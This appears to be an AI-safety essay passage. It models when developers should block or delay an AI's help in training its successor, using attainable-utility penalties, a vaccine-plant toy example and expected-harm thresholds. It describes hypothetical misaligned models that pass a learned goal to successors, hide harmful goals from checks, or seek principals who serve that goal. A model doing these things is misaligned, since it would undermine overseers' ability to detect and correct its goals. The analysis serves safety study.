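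Anthropic has declared that it has reached the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November that bases this on expectations of future models, not on observations of current ones. According to the company's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that model has probably not met the threshold. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

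When Claude writes training code, Anthropic owns the code and the resulting model. If Claude has no special influence over the new model, Claude's retained power hardly changes, and the auxiliary-goal penalty for this work is close to 0 however capable the new model is. The work may score very highly on the written goal, because the company asked for better models.

This case differs from the vaccine plant because of the learned goal. Anthropic's staff may have no interest in a strange goal that a model learned in training, but the next model might learn the same one, either because its training is similar or because its predecessor helped write its training material. A misaligned AI could then have a recipient that shares its goal without seeking one out. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the new model inherits whatever goal its predecessor learned, and that a successor with the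 same goal would be worth 90 units to the old model. The old model's attainable utility on its learned goal then rises from 10 to 28, a penalty of 1.8.

Designers can reach the same 1.8 without knowing the learned goal. When they score the AI on an auxiliary goal, they can assume that the new model's goal changes along with the old one's a fifth of the time, as in the versions of POWER where goals vary together. To set that fraction, they need to know how often goals pass from one model to the next. They could estimate this by giving a model a harmless quirk, letting it help train a successor, and checking whether the quirk reappears. The result would be imperfect evidence about harmful goals, which a model might have reason to hide, but developers could measure it.

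The handovers also come in a chain. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, explains that each model which takes over more of the research brings the next one sooner, and so leaves less time to check a model before it starts helping to build its successor. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help develop later ones, though the model may do safety work in the meantime, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The article reports on a 30 November essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants the United States Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The company has also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Critics replied that a legal limit would depend on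 the regulators who control it, which is the worry about concentrated power in another form.

### The price of blocking every handover

A designer who can't tell which handover is harmful might block them all. An own-goal penalty with a high enough weight does this, since the AI then builds nothing. Whether blocking them all is justified depends on how likely misalignment is and how much harm it would do.

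Let $p = 0.9$ be the chance that the AI is aligned. If it is misaligned, let 0.1 be the chance that its principals serve its learned goal. Blocking costs the ministry 90 units whenever the AI is aligned, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 90 = 81. The harmful handover happens with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If it would do $H$ units of harm, blocking pays only if:

$$0.01 \times H > 81, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad H > 8{,}100$$

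The calculation slightly favors the block because it leaves out the 90 useful units that a misaligned AI also produces when its ministry makes vaccines. Counting them would add 8.1 to the loss and raise the threshold to 8,910.

A harm of 8,100 units is 90 times as large as the good the plant does. Needless sedation could ruin many lives, but a factory of the same size could hardly do 90 times as much harm with sedatives as it does good with vaccines, so blocking does not seem worthwhile in the plant's case. The answer could be different for an AI that helps to build its successor. The harm from a very capable model with a bad goal has no obvious upper limit, and estimates of it vary so widely that the threshold is of little use without agreement on the size of the harm.

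The result is also sensitive to $p$. If the AI were as likely to be misaligned as aligned, the expected loss would fall to 45 and the chance of a harmful handover would rise to 0.05, so blocking would be worthwhile if the harm exceeded 900 units, ten times the plant's value. People who argue about whether to restrain AI systems often disagree about $p$. Amodei holds that the risks depend heavily on AI developers' choices, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

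The 0.1 chance that a misaligned AI's principals serve its goal assumes that the AI doesn't choose them. A misaligned AI that was free to choose would look for a ministry like the sedative one. If it always found one, the chance of harm would be 0.1 instead of 0.01, and blocking would be worthwhile above 810 units. Having people choose the recipient therefore removes nine-tenths of the risk in this example, and the ministry still gets its vaccines. Human choice helps less with AI successors, because people choose the company that owns the new model but don't directly choose the goal that the model learns.

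A waiting period loses much less value than a ban. Suppose the handed-over capacity is useful for one year before something better replaces it. A 14-day delay loses 14/365 of the 81 units, or about 3.1. If checks during the delay would catch half of the harmful handovers, the delay is worthwhile once the harm exceeds 3.1/0.005, or about 620 units. A 90-day delay loses about 20 units. If it raised the share caught from a half to four-fifths, the additional 76 days would be worthwhile only if the harm exceeded about 5,600 units.

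Both shares are guesses, and checks that can't reveal a learned goal might catch almost nothing in either period. The loss from waiting could also be larger than the formula gives. Amodei called even the six-week postponement very substantial, because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and a developer that waits alone may lose its lead to one that doesn't.
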